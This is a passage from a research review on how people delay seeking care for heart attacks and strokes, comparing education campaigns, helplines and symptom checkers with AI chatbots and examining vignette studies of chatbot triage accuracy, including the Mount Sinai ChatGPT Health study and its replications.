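In the other version, the chatbot answers the question he asked. It recommends an antacid, loose clothing and staying upright, and suggests seeing a doctor if the problem lasts more than a few days, all of which is reasonable advice for heartburn. He takes the antacid, and the tightness happens to fade at 20:30, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. Since he has his answer, he doesn't mention the tightness to his wife at 21:15. When the pain spreads to his arm at 22:15, he asks the chatbot whether heartburn can cause pain in other places, reads that it sometimes can, and takes another antacid. At 23:40 he is sweating and his wife calls the ambulance. He reaches the hospital at 00:40, 1 hour 15 minutes later than if he had never asked the chatbot.

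His decision time, counted from 20:00, is about ten minutes in the first version, 3 hours 40 minutes in the second, and 2 hours 15 minutes without a chatbot. The journey after the call takes an hour in all three cases. The second version also depends on his wife hearing about the pain later than she would have without the chatbot. If he had told her at 21:15 anyway, she might have overruled both him and the chatbot.

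## Learning from campaigns, helplines and symptom checkers

For decades before chatbots, health services tried to shorten prehospital delay, mostly by teaching people about symptoms in advance. *A systematic review of educational interventions aiming to reduce prehospital delay* (Hoschar, Albarqouni and Ladwig, 2020) covered 18 such programs for heart attacks and unstable angina, a closely related condition. Ten made no significant difference to delay. Five of the successful programs reported a change in median delay, with reductions ranging from 17 to 324 minutes and a median reduction of 40. If the Dutch estimate of the harm from waiting holds, arriving 40 minutes sooner would lower a heart attack patient's risk of dying within a year by about 9% in relative terms.

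Even 40 minutes is probably too optimistic, because successes were rarer in the better studies. Delay fell in only one of the five randomized trials in the review, compared with seven of the 13 other studies. Most of those 13 compared patients who fell ill before a campaign with patients who fell ill during or after it, so any other improvement over the same years would be counted as an effect of the campaign.

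### Teaching people before the emergency

The largest of the randomized trials was REACT (Rapid Early Action for Coronary Treatment), which Russell Luepker and colleagues published in 2000. They matched 20 American cities in pairs and randomly chose one city from each pair for an 18-month program of mass media, community events and education for patients and professionals. They compared delay among 20,364 people who came to emergency departments with chest pain and left with a diagnosis of coronary heart disease.

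Median delay was 140 minutes in both groups of cities at the start. It then fell by 4.7% a year in the cities with the program and by 6.8% a year in the cities without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 4.7% fall was statistically significant, so without the comparison cities the program would have appeared to work.

The program raised ambulance use among these patients by 20% relative to the comparison cities, and surveys showed that the public had learned its messages. The number of people coming in with chest pain did not rise significantly, so there was no sign of a large increase in false alarms.

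The American College of Cardiology's *Rapid early action for coronary treatment* (2010) lists possible reasons why delay did not fall faster. The messages may have been flawed, too weak or aimed at the wrong people, and a delay of 140 minutes may have left little room for improvement. The extra ambulance calls may also have added time, since patients who call have to wait for the crew, while those who go by car can leave at once. An ambulance can still be the better choice, because the crew can record an ECG and treat a cardiac arrest on the way. If a study measured only the time taken to reach hospital, good advice to call an ambulance would appear slightly harmful.

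In *A Randomized Clinical Trial to Reduce Patient Prehospital Delay to Treatment*, Dracup, McKinley and colleagues (2009) studied 3,522 people with known coronary heart disease, whose average age was 67. They randomly assigned half to receive one-to-one education and counseling about symptoms and what to do. Over the next two years, 565 of the participants came to an emergency department with symptoms of a heart attack or unstable angina. The median delay was 2.20 hours in the educated group and 2.25 hours in the control group, a difference of three minutes.

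The education did have some effect. After their symptoms began, 22% of the educated patients took aspirin, compared with 10% of the others. They were also more likely to call an ambulance if the symptoms came within six months of the session, but over the full two years ambulance use was no higher.

In Dublin, Mary Mooney and colleagues (2014) got a very different result. They recruited 1,944 patients admitted to five hospitals with a heart attack or unstable angina, and gave half of them a 40-minute session and a phone call a month later. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the session taught patients to name a person they would notify, use an ambulance and not consult a general practitioner. Over the next two years, 314 patients came back with symptoms. Those who had received the session took a median of 1.7 hours to reach the hospital, compared with 7.1 hours for the others. They also told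 someone about their symptoms sooner, and fewer of them went to a general practitioner first, but ambulance use did not differ between the groups.

### What set the Dublin trial apart

The Dublin session closely resembled the one that Dracup and colleagues used. Both drew on Leventhal's theory, lasted about 40 minutes, involved a relative or friend and ended with a plan for the next attack. Their content therefore can't easily explain why the Dublin session cut delay by more than five hours and the other by three minutes.

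One difference, noted by Hoschar and colleagues, is that the Dublin nurses rehearsed the plan with each patient in role play. Dublin patients also had more time to save, because they had taken about four hours to reach the hospital the first time, whereas the control group in the trial by Dracup and colleagues took little more than two. Many people in Ireland also saw a general practitioner first, so a plan that removes this step can save much more time there than in a country where fewer people do so.

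Part of the gap opened because the control group got slower. Trinity College Dublin's *Simple Educational Initiative Dramatically Reduces Pre-Hospital Delay for Patients* (2014) reports that patients who had the session arrived 62% faster than at their first admission, while the control group took almost a third longer. These percentages imply first delays of about 4.5 hours for the session group and 5.3 hours for the control group. If so, the session group's delay fell by 2.8 hours, the control group's rose by 1.8, and the remaining 0.8 hours of the gap predated the trial. It isn't clear why the control patients became so much slower, and chance may have played a part, since only 137 of them returned.

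The trial also compared only patients who came back, and the session seems to have affected who did. About 18% of the session group returned, compared with 14% of the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the session persuaded some people to come in promptly with symptoms they would otherwise have ignored, their short delays would lower the group's median without anyone else arriving sooner. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap in delay, but the same problem will affect any study of chatbots that measures delay only among people who reach a hospital.

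According to Hoschar and colleagues, the delay times in Dublin came from the patients, whereas Dracup and colleagues took theirs from medical records. Patients who have spent 40 minutes learning to come in quickly may remember their delay as shorter than it was. Hoschar and colleagues rated all five randomized trials as having a high risk of this kind of bias. The Dublin result is therefore decent evidence that a rehearsed plan can shorten delay, but poor evidence that it typically saves five hours.

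### A campaign after which delay got worse

Researchers have also directly tested the common-sense model as the basis for a campaign. *Heart Attack Education and EMS Response in High-Risk, Low EMS Usage Areas* (Bray, Nehme and colleagues, 2026) reports on Heart Matters, a trial in eight areas of Victoria, Australia, with about 792,000 adults. Each area started without the program and switched to it at a randomly chosen time between late 2021 and early 2023 (a stepped-wedge design). Local coordinators ran 484 education sessions, and the program mailed heart attack action plans to 174,110 households. The materials covered symptoms, personal risk and common reasons for not calling an ambulance.

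Ambulance use fell from 68.6% of patients before the switch to 63.4% after it. The adjusted drop was larger, at about nine percentage points. Among patients who had a procedure to reopen an artery, the share who reached a hospital within two hours fell from 46% to 28%. Their median delay rose from 136 to 229 minutes, although the adjusted estimate was too imprecise to rule out a shorter delay.

The trial's timing explains some of this. In a stepped-wedge trial, most of the control months come at the start. Here the first two coincided with a COVID-19 Omicron wave, when 73% of patients came by ambulance. Floods later hit much of the state. The researchers adjusted for calendar period, but with only eight areas they had little information to separate the program's effect from the effects of other events.

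The program also reached too few people to have caused the whole decline. Only about a quarter of the residents surveyed in the program areas recalled any of its messages. If patients recalled them at the same rate, and the messages delayed every patient who recalled them and would otherwise have arrived early, the share arriving early would have fallen by about 12 points from its initial 46%. The adjusted estimate was a 23-point fall, and its confidence interval, from 10 to 36, only just includes 12.

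A smaller harm is still possible. Residents at the sessions brought up ambulance costs and reports of long waits, and Bray and colleagues suspect that discussing these worries discouraged some people from calling. In the common-sense model's terms, the sessions may have helped people understand heart attacks but made them view calling for help less favorably. A chatbot could have the same effect if it answers a question about chest pain with accurate remarks about ambulance fees and crowded emergency rooms.

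### Stroke campaigns and the role of the bystander

The best results for a mass campaign come from stroke. In February 2009, the English Department of Health began advertising the FAST test (Face, Arm, Speech, Time), which checks for a drooping face, a weak arm and slurred speech. "Time" means "time to call 999." The advertisements ran again in short bursts almost every year, and the campaign had cost £10.2 million by 2013, according to *Medical Attention Seeking After Transient Ischemic Attack and Minor Stroke*.

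Wolters, Paul and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained impact of UK FAST-test public education on response to stroke*, compared patients in and around Oxford before and after the campaign's launch. Among 668 people with major strokes, the median time to seeking help fell from 53 to 31 minutes, and to hospital arrival from 185 to 119 minutes. The odds of arriving within three hours and of contacting the emergency services directly both roughly doubled.

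The median time before seeking help fell by 22 minutes, a third of the 66-minute fall in the median overall delay. The medians for each stage don't necessarily add up to the overall median, but much of the gain seems to have come after someone sought help, probably because more people called an ambulance and fewer called a doctor's office. The study had no comparison region, so improvements in ambulance or stroke services over the same decade may have contributed.

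The same Oxford group found that the campaign made no difference for minor strokes and transient ischemic attacks (TIAs, in which stroke symptoms soon pass), according to NeuroNews International's *Medical attention seeking for TIAs and minor stroke*. This matters because the risk of a major stroke is high in the hours and days after a TIA, and urgent treatment greatly reduces it.

The contrast is most likely due to who decides whether to seek help. A bystander sought help in about 90% of the major strokes, and FAST gives bystanders three things to look for in someone else. A person with a minor stroke is more often able to judge the symptoms alone. *Barriers Associated with Help-Seeking for Stroke Symptoms Despite Public Awareness Campaigns*, based on interviews with 602 patients and 128 witnesses, also found that milder strokes had fewer of the FAST symptoms. A chatbot can add the most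 where FAST failed, when someone has puzzling symptoms but can still type, though good advice is also hardest to give in those cases.

The Australian Heart Foundation's Warning Signs campaign, which taught the public to recognize heart attacks, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Hoschar and colleagues cite a study of 199 patients in which those aware of the campaign had about three times the odds of arriving within two hours. But *Impact of the “Warning Signs Campaign” on Characteristics of Patients*, which covered 4,339 patients at ten hospitals, found no improvement in the time to first medical contact during or after the campaign. People who notice and remember health advertisements may be quicker to seek care anyway. Comparing chatbot users with people who didn't ask a chatbot has the same weakness, because the users chose to ask.

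| Intervention | Design | Change in delay | Change in ambulance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACT, United States | 20 cities, randomized in pairs | No difference between groups | Up 20% relative to comparison cities |
| Dracup and colleagues, three countries | 3,522 patients, randomized | 2.20 against 2.25 hours | 63.6% against 66.9%, not significant |
| Mooney and colleagues, Ireland | 1,944 patients, randomized | 1.7 against 7.1 hours | No difference |
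| Heart Matters, Australia | 8 areas, stepped wedge | Arrivals within two hours fell from 46% to 28% | Down 9 points after adjustment |
| FAST, major strokes, England | 668 patients, before and after | 185 to 119 minutes | More direct contact with emergency services |
| Warning Signs, Australia | 4,339 patients, before, during and after | No improvement | 55%, 58% and 58%, not significant |

### Why people learned more and waited as long

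The patients Dracup and colleagues taught arrived no sooner, although Hoschar and colleagues point out that these patients scored higher on a standard test of knowledge about heart attacks. *A Time Series Evaluation of the FAST National Stroke Awareness Campaign* reports that stroke campaigns before FAST also improved people's knowledge but did little to change their behavior.

One explanation is that people forget what they were taught. Only 16% of the patients in the trial by Dracup and colleagues had a suspected attack within two years, so most of those who needed the advice had heard it many months before. The short-lived rise in ambulance calls fits this explanation, as does Bray and colleagues' finding that the benefits of a large Australian media campaign shrank within months of its end. But forgetting can't be the full explanation, since the educated patients still took aspirin more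 often. Some of them evidently suspected a heart problem and remembered part of the advice, yet left home no earlier than anyone else.

Knowing the symptoms of a heart attack is also different from recognizing one's own. A person can know that chest pain and arm pain are symptoms and still blame an ache in the jaw on a tooth. Garrido and colleagues suggest that people may also know the symptoms without believing that they are at risk. In their Spanish sample, 98% of the heart attack patients had at least one major risk factor, but only a third connected their symptoms with the heart. Unlike a television message, a chatbot can tell a particular person that his age, smoking and diabetes make the tightness in his chest more worrying, if he mentions them or it asks.

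Campaigns may also reach the wrong people. Of those who filled in evaluation forms after Heart Matters sessions, 73% were over 65 and 65% were women. Earlier research by the same team found the poorest awareness and the slowest responses most consistently in men under 60. Chatbots have a younger audience, so they may reach some people who don't attend community talks.

Finally, some delays have nothing to do with knowledge, so more information about symptoms would not shorten them. A person who knows the symptoms may still delay because they live alone, fear the bill or have no one to look after the children. Akhter and colleagues describe men who put off care because of their financial responsibilities and women who did so because they worried about their families.

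### Asking someone else first

Education happens before an emergency, whereas most chatbot conversations about symptoms happen during one, if they happen at all. In that respect, a chatbot is more like the people and services patients already turn to when they feel ill.

Patients who have a relative or bystander with them generally reach care sooner. Akhter and colleagues report this for men and women with heart attacks, and married patients also tend to decide faster than unmarried ones. Garrido and colleagues cite longer delays among people who live alone or are alone when symptoms start. The Dublin trial adds some experimental support, since patients in the session group told someone sooner and arrived sooner, although the trial did not separately test the effect of telling someone.

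Having someone present is different from asking for advice, however. A wife in the same room can see how ill her husband looks and call for help despite his objections. A brother who hears about "a bit of indigestion" over the phone has only the patient's version, and he may agree with it. Relatives can also be in denial, and Hoschar and colleagues note that the Dublin session took this into account when patients chose whom to tell. Akhter and colleagues report that some women have to wait for a family member to accompany them. The studies of bystanders mostly measure presence, so they provide little evidence about advice alone, which is all a chatbot can offer.

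Seeing a family doctor first is associated with longer delay. *Nine-year comparison of presentation and management of acute coronary syndromes in Ireland* found that patients referred by a primary care doctor got treatment significantly later than those who went directly to the hospital, in both 1994 and 2003. The patients in northern Sweden who first contacted primary care were also slow to arrive. Garrido and colleagues cite similar findings for people who consulted a physician instead of calling an ambulance.

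Such a visit can delay care because the patient has to get an appointment, travel and wait, and a doctor who suspects a heart attack then has to send him to a hospital anyway. As in Sweden, though, the patients who take this route may simply have milder symptoms. The Dublin trial provides limited evidence that the visit itself causes delay. Patients in its session were told to skip the general practitioner, fewer of them went to one, and they arrived earlier. But the session changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from skipping the visit.

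A chatbot consultation takes minutes because there is no wait to be seen. It could still delay urgent care by hours through false reassurance, or shorten the delay by hours if it sends someone straight to the hospital who would otherwise have waited until morning for an appointment.

Telephone lines remove the travel and the wait for an appointment. England's NHS 111, for example, takes calls about urgent problems that don't seem to be emergencies. A call handler works through a scripted assessment on a computer and can arrange an ambulance during the same call. Researchers often study whether callers followed the advice rather than how long they delayed seeking care. Some callers stay at home after being advised to go to an emergency department, and others go after being told they don't need to.

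Whether patients follow advice is a poor measure of how long they delay. A man who is told to go to the hospital and goes six hours later has followed the advice, and so has a woman who was already getting ready to go when she called. Studies of delay often have a different problem, because they treat the call as the end of the delay. Hellström Ängerud and colleagues measured delay only up to a call to a telephone nurse, so a patient whom the nurse wrongly reassured would have had a short delay in their data. A chatbot study that counted the conversation as first contact would likewise miss any further delay the chatbot caused by wrongly reassuring people.

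Web search is the closest earlier equivalent to an AI health conversation for someone who wants an answer in private. David Levine and Ateev Mehrotra (2021) tested its effect with 5,000 American adults. Each participant read a case, named the most likely diagnosis and chose how urgently the patient needed care, then searched the internet and answered again. After the search, the share of correct diagnoses rose from about 50% to 54%, while the share of correct choices about urgency stayed at about 74%.

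Searching helped a few people identify an illness correctly but did not improve their judgment of what to do about it. The common-sense model would predict a larger effect, because people who change their minds about what an illness is should also change their view of its consequences. Perhaps the change was too small to matter, or participants already had a view about urgency that did not depend on the diagnosis. They were also judging someone else's symptoms and were not in pain or afraid themselves. The experiment does not estimate delay in real patients, whose searches may take longer and frighten them more.

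### Symptom checkers

Symptom checkers came closer to what people now ask of chatbots. A user enters a complaint, answers set questions, and gets a list of possible causes and a recommended level of care. *Patient Perspectives on a Symptom Assessment App in Emergency Care* (Schorr, Schmieding and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier tests of these programs, which found that their diagnoses are often wrong but their triage advice is better, at about the standard of telephone triage. When the programs err, they tend to be too cautious.

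Cautious advice should shorten delay in emergencies, but only if people follow it. Some of the patients Schorr and colleagues interviewed doubted they would take an app seriously if it told them to seek emergency care. Users have good reason for that doubt if a program often gives urgent warnings about minor complaints, and they may then ignore a warning in a real emergency.

Aaron Winn and colleagues (2019) used data from Buoy, an American symptom checker that asked people what care they intended to seek before the assessment and again after it. Some users changed their plans to more urgent care and others to less urgent care. This is better than testing the advice alone because it includes the user's starting point. But it measures only intended adherence, and the data did not show whether the people who planned to go to an emergency department went, or when. A change toward less urgent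 care is also not a harm by itself, since many users have nothing that needs urgent treatment.

A German project called AkuSym ran a randomized trial with real patients at two emergency departments of the Charité hospital in Berlin and an out-of-hours practice in another hospital. Staff recruited people who had come without a referral and whose complaints the triage nurse had rated as less urgent. Half of them used the symptom checker Ada on a tablet before they saw the doctor, and the other half saw the doctor as usual.

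AkuSym could not measure the effect of Ada on prehospital delay because every participant had already arrived at the hospital. It also excluded the most urgent patients, for whom a delay would have mattered most. Staff were on hand to explain the app, and people using it at home would not have that help. A trial like this can test whether a symptom checker helps patients describe their complaint or changes the consultation, but a good result would not imply that the app brings people to the hospital sooner.

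The interviews suggest that even the effect on the consultation was small. Schorr and colleagues spoke with 18 patients who had used Ada in the trial, and 13 thought it had made no difference to their conversation with the doctor. In 16 cases, neither the patient nor the doctor mentioned the result. Some patients forgot about it as soon as the doctor walked in, while others thought the doctor was too busy or saw no need to bring it up. All but one said they would consider using such an app again, including away from the hospital, but this is only stated interest from people who had volunteered for an interview and whose average age was 36.

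### How far the comparison with a chatbot goes

Telephone triage lines are the closest match to AI health conversations in purpose, because callers describe symptoms as they happen, answer questions and hear how urgently to act. Symptom checkers are the closest in form, since no human responds. But both follow a set procedure, which a chatbot need not do. A caller to NHS 111 who mentions heartburn will still have to answer questions about chest pain and will receive a recommendation about care. If the same person asks a chatbot what to take for heartburn, it can suggest a remedy without doing either.

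| Earlier source of advice | What a chatbot shares with it | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Media campaign | The same facts about symptoms | A campaign also reaches people who would never ask, but long before they need it |
| One-to-one education | Advice that can fit the person's own history | The nurse starts the conversation, and the patient already knows he has heart disease |
| Relative or friend | An informal conversation at home | A relative can see the patient, overrule him and call for help |
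| Family doctor | An explanation that the patient may trust | A doctor can examine the patient and record an ECG, but only after a wait |
| Telephone line | Questions and advice while symptoms are going on | The call handler follows a script and can arrange an ambulance |
| Web search | Privacy, speed and a question in the user's own words | A search offers many pages to compare, while a chatbot gives one answer and can ask questions back |
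| Symptom checker | An automatic assessment of typed symptoms | A symptom checker asks set questions and always recommends a level of care |

Timing is the best reason to think a chatbot could do better than the education trials. It can respond to the actual symptom within minutes, so the user doesn't have to remember a lesson from last year or work out whether it applies. REACT's failure does not rule out an effect from advice given when symptoms occur. However, the Dublin and FAST results both seem to have depended on involving another person and going directly to emergency care. A chatbot that explains the symptoms well but leaves the user to decide alone would provide neither.

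A reduction in delay of 20 to 40 minutes among people who use a chatbot during an emergency would be in line with the more successful campaigns. A reduction of several hours is possible for someone who would otherwise have gone to bed, but it would be surprising as an average. There is no good reason to assume that chatbots must shorten delay at all.

Such a benefit could also be real but not show up in citywide figures. In Pew's survey, 17% of older Americans used chatbots for health. Even if all of them asked one during a heart attack and each saved 40 minutes, the average delay in that age group would fall by less than seven minutes. In REACT, the yearly trend in the comparison cities was uncertain by about 11 minutes in either direction.

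## Testing whether the advice is urgent enough

A chatbot can shorten delay most directly by telling people with an emergency to get care at once. Researchers usually test this with vignettes, which are written descriptions of patients. The method is inexpensive, puts nobody at risk and lets researchers repeat a case many times with one detail changed. But the results depend heavily on the test's design. The best-known finding, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies in January 2026, rests on four vignettes about two illnesses.

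### How to build a vignette test

To test whether a chatbot would tell the man with chest tightness to go to hospital, a researcher first writes his case. Tightness that faded and came back after dinner would be a harder test than crushing pain, sweating and a gray face, and closer to what many patients feel. She also decides how much he reveals in his message. If he mentions his smoking and the episode on the stairs, the chatbot doesn't have to ask about them, but a man who only wants to know what helps heartburn would probably mention neither.

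The researcher then needs a correct answer to compare the advice with. Usually several doctors read each case separately and pick a level of urgency from a short scale. They may judge by what the message contains or by the diagnosis its writer had in mind. The diagnosis is a harder standard for the chatbot to meet, because a message about thirst and nausea may not contain enough information to identify diabetic ketoacidosis. Scoring is also harder if the scale jumps from "now" to "within 24 to 48 hours," because advice to see a doctor today has no obvious place on it.

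A researcher can test what sways the advice by changing one detail of a case, such as by adding that the patient's wife thinks his symptoms are only heartburn. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the researcher should repeat each version before concluding that the detail changed the advice. Extra versions make the comparison more precise, but sixteen versions of one case still cover only one illness.

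The researcher also chooses how the chatbot must answer. A single letter is easy to score, but ordinary users don't ask for one. A prose answer is more realistic, but a person or another language model then has to judge how urgent the advice is. She can test either the product the public uses or the underlying model, which programmers reach through a connection called an API. Testing through the API leaves out the product's own instructions and safeguards.

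Finally, she counts errors in both directions, since overall accuracy can hide the dangerous ones. If four of 30 vignettes are emergencies, a chatbot could miss all four and still score 87%. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never under-triage, but it would over-triage everyone who didn't need to go.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began the test described in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race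 and gender, whether family or friends minimized the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care. The barriers included a lack of insurance or transportation, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The team collected 960 responses in three days.

Three physicians set the correct urgency for each vignette on a four-level scale, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Their agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One of the three had compiled the guidelines for all of them, which probably raised their agreement. They settled on a single correct level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two adjacent levels for the other half, which the study calls edge cases.

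| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |

ChatGPT Health over-triaged 64.8% of people who could have stayed at home, but according to Healthcare Brew (2026), it sent none of them to an emergency room and instead gave advice such as booking a doctor's appointment. Most of these errors came from messages without objective data, where the rate was 95%, compared with 34% when the message included test results.

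The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, all about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of the 32 asthma responses but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement. The asthma patient had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the amount of air the patient could blow out was 62% of their personal best, and carbon dioxide was building up in their blood, which can mean that a patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and then advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

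All five ketoacidosis errors came from the version with laboratory results. In several of them, ChatGPT Health named ketoacidosis as a possibility or the likely diagnosis but described the patient's normal potassium or steady vital signs as reassuring. More information made its advice worse here, although objective data improved accuracy in the study overall.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that four vignettes were too few to support a claim about emergencies. The team responded by testing four textbook emergencies (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta) on January 27, and ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Both rates depend on which illnesses the team chose, so neither is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies among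 its users. No scenario had a heart attack as its diagnosis. The closest was new chest pain on exertion, for which the physicians wanted a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

The study also tested whether ChatGPT Health gives different advice when someone else plays down the symptoms. Among edge cases, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a remark and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. The reported odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This is much larger than the fourfold difference in rates, partly because the statistical model accounts for recommendations shifting far more easily in some cases than in others.

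This result is weaker evidence of danger than the odds ratio suggests. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were toward less urgent care and 19 toward more urgent. Only three of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the range the physicians accepted, so at least 18 of the 21 downward shifts ended at a level they considered reasonable. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, the remark made no significant difference. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect either, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one.

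### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios," because health conversations in ChatGPT don't usually go the way they did in the study. Medical Economics reported that OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions and add context.

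The prompt did rule out follow-up questions. It told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues told reviewers that they had not tested any other wording. They defended the format because it makes scoring reproducible, and argued that real users would describe their symptoms less completely, so real performance was unlikely to be better. OpenAI's objection and this defense can both be right. Users do leave things out, but a chatbot can ask for what is missing, so real performance depends heavily on whether it does.

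### What happened when others repeated the test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much of the result came from the evaluation format. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through APIs because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work.

Researchers wrote an asthma case and gave it to five models 25 times in each of two formats, one requiring a letter as the answer and the other allowing a free response. The case's content was the same in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose emergency care when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended it every time when it could answer freely. With free responses, GPT-5.2's emergency recommendations rose from 4 of 25 to all 25, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 6 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 recommended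 emergency care every time in both formats.

This suggested that forcing the models to answer with a letter had caused the failures, and the team drew that conclusion in an earlier version of the paper. They then ran a closer replication with the original 60 vignettes, using only the reference variant of each (a white man with no remark playing down the symptoms and no barrier to care). They also had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, and a physician checked that the facts and the urgency had not changed. Six models answered in four formats.

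| Wording | Form of answer | Within the accepted range, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free-text answers no longer helped. Combined with patients' wording, they gave the lowest accuracy and the most under-triage, while requiring a letter answer to the same wording gave the highest accuracy. Moving from the original format to patients' wording and free text lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by about nine percentage points, but changed the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models by less than one.

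The two asthma cases show how much the advice depends on how a case is written. All five models recommended emergency care for every patient in the team's own asthma case when it was presented in free text. None of the six models' 12 responses recommended it for the Mount Sinai vignette without test results, rewritten in a patient's words.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four reference versions in the original data. This 25% is a fairer comparison with their own results than 51.6%, because their main replication did not include the other variants. But it is not a better estimate of how ChatGPT Health handled these cases. For the asthma patient without test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 variants, and the reference version happened to be the exception.

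They did run all 16 variants of the two symptom-only emergencies on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in 13 of 16 responses when the prompt had no minimizing remark, but in only 3 of 16 when it had one. The sample is small, but the effect is large, and it appeared in clear emergencies, where the Mount Sinai team had found no significant effect on ChatGPT Health. A man who writes that his wife thinks his symptoms are nothing serious may therefore get worse advice from one model than from another.

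### Why "get seen today" is hard to score

Much of the free-text under-triage came from advice that did not fit the scale. When the patient with possible ketoacidosis had no test results, the models' typical advice was to check his glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check. That advice is less urgent than "go to the ER now" but far more urgent than "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours."

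Two language models scored the answers and were told to judge the main recommendation and ignore any backup advice. They usually assigned same-day advice to the 24-to-48-hour level, and every free-text error on the emergency vignettes was same-day advice scored this way. The two models disagreed on one set of six answers about ketoacidosis, where one counted a single answer as emergency advice and the other counted five.

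Someone told to get seen today might arrive in two hours, while someone told to see a doctor within 48 hours might wait two days. A test that scores both pieces of advice the same way can't detect this difference in delay.

Conditional advice has an added problem, because its urgency depends on information the chatbot doesn't have yet. With the same answer, the patient goes to hospital tonight if his ketones are high and may stay at home if they are normal. Of the free-text answers, 60% made more urgent care conditional on missing information, and 37% included at least one direct question. A test that ends after one message scores such an answer as if it were the final advice. It also can't show whether the patient owns ketone strips, uses them or reports the result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore propose tests in which researchers script the patient's replies, so that a model can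 get the missing information before it gives its final advice.

Scoring may not explain the whole gap. The models gave their letter and prose answers in separate responses, so the prose advice may have been less urgent than the letter answers, as the team acknowledges. A physician on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as clinically safe, but that is one person's view of a small sample. The physician also did not think the asthma case needed an emergency department, which casts doubt on the label behind 28 of the original 33 errors. That label seems easier to defend for the version with test results, which showed rising carbon dioxide, than for the version that described only symptoms.

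### Missing questions and mixed signals

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether chatbots ask for information when they need it. It used 500 cases built from collections of medical dialogues and consultations, with each patient's story revealed in one to three steps. At each step, the right action was to ask for more information, suggest self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent care, or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 sorted the chatbots' answers into these four groups. The main test covered 11 models and 269 steps.

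When the models in *CARE-BENCH* should have asked for more information, they did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The models' most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit before they had enough information to choose. These results weaken OpenAI's defense of ChatGPT Health, since the ability to hold a conversation is of little use if the chatbot doesn't ask the question that matters. They don't refute that defense, because *CARE-BENCH* did not test ChatGPT Health.

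When the patient did need urgent care, the models recommended it 73% of the time without the instruction and 76% with it. The urgent category included same-day care, so the gap in the Mount Sinai scale doesn't explain these failures. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 15.7% of urgent cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 19.6%, Gemini Pro in 45.1%, and HuatuoGPT-o1, a model made for medicine, in 86.3%.

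Hua and colleagues also show how a single answer can give conflicting signals about urgency. On May 20, 2026, they told ChatGPT-5.5 that they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The answer began with advice to sit down, sip water and eat something light. It then listed more than a dozen symptoms that would call for an ambulance, followed by common causes such as dehydration and poor sleep. The questions needed to judge the case came last. Each part is reasonable, but a dizzy reader might stop after the opening advice and miss the emergency symptoms.

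A scorer has to reduce such an answer to one action, and people disagree about which one. After carefully reviewing 120 answers, one reviewer agreed with GPT-5.5's sorting 95% of the time and another 85%. GPT-5.5 also helped write the cases and was one of the models tested, which could have biased the results in its favor, but the review found no sign that it favored OpenAI's models. A limit of roughly 225 words per answer may have cut off some models before they reached their main advice. This could have affected 14% of the answers given without the instruction.

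### Psychiatric emergencies

The Mount Sinai team found that ChatGPT Health responded inconsistently to messages about suicidal thoughts. It is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line in high-risk situations, but it did so in only 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, the banner appeared for all 16 variants that described only symptoms and for none of the 16 that added test results.

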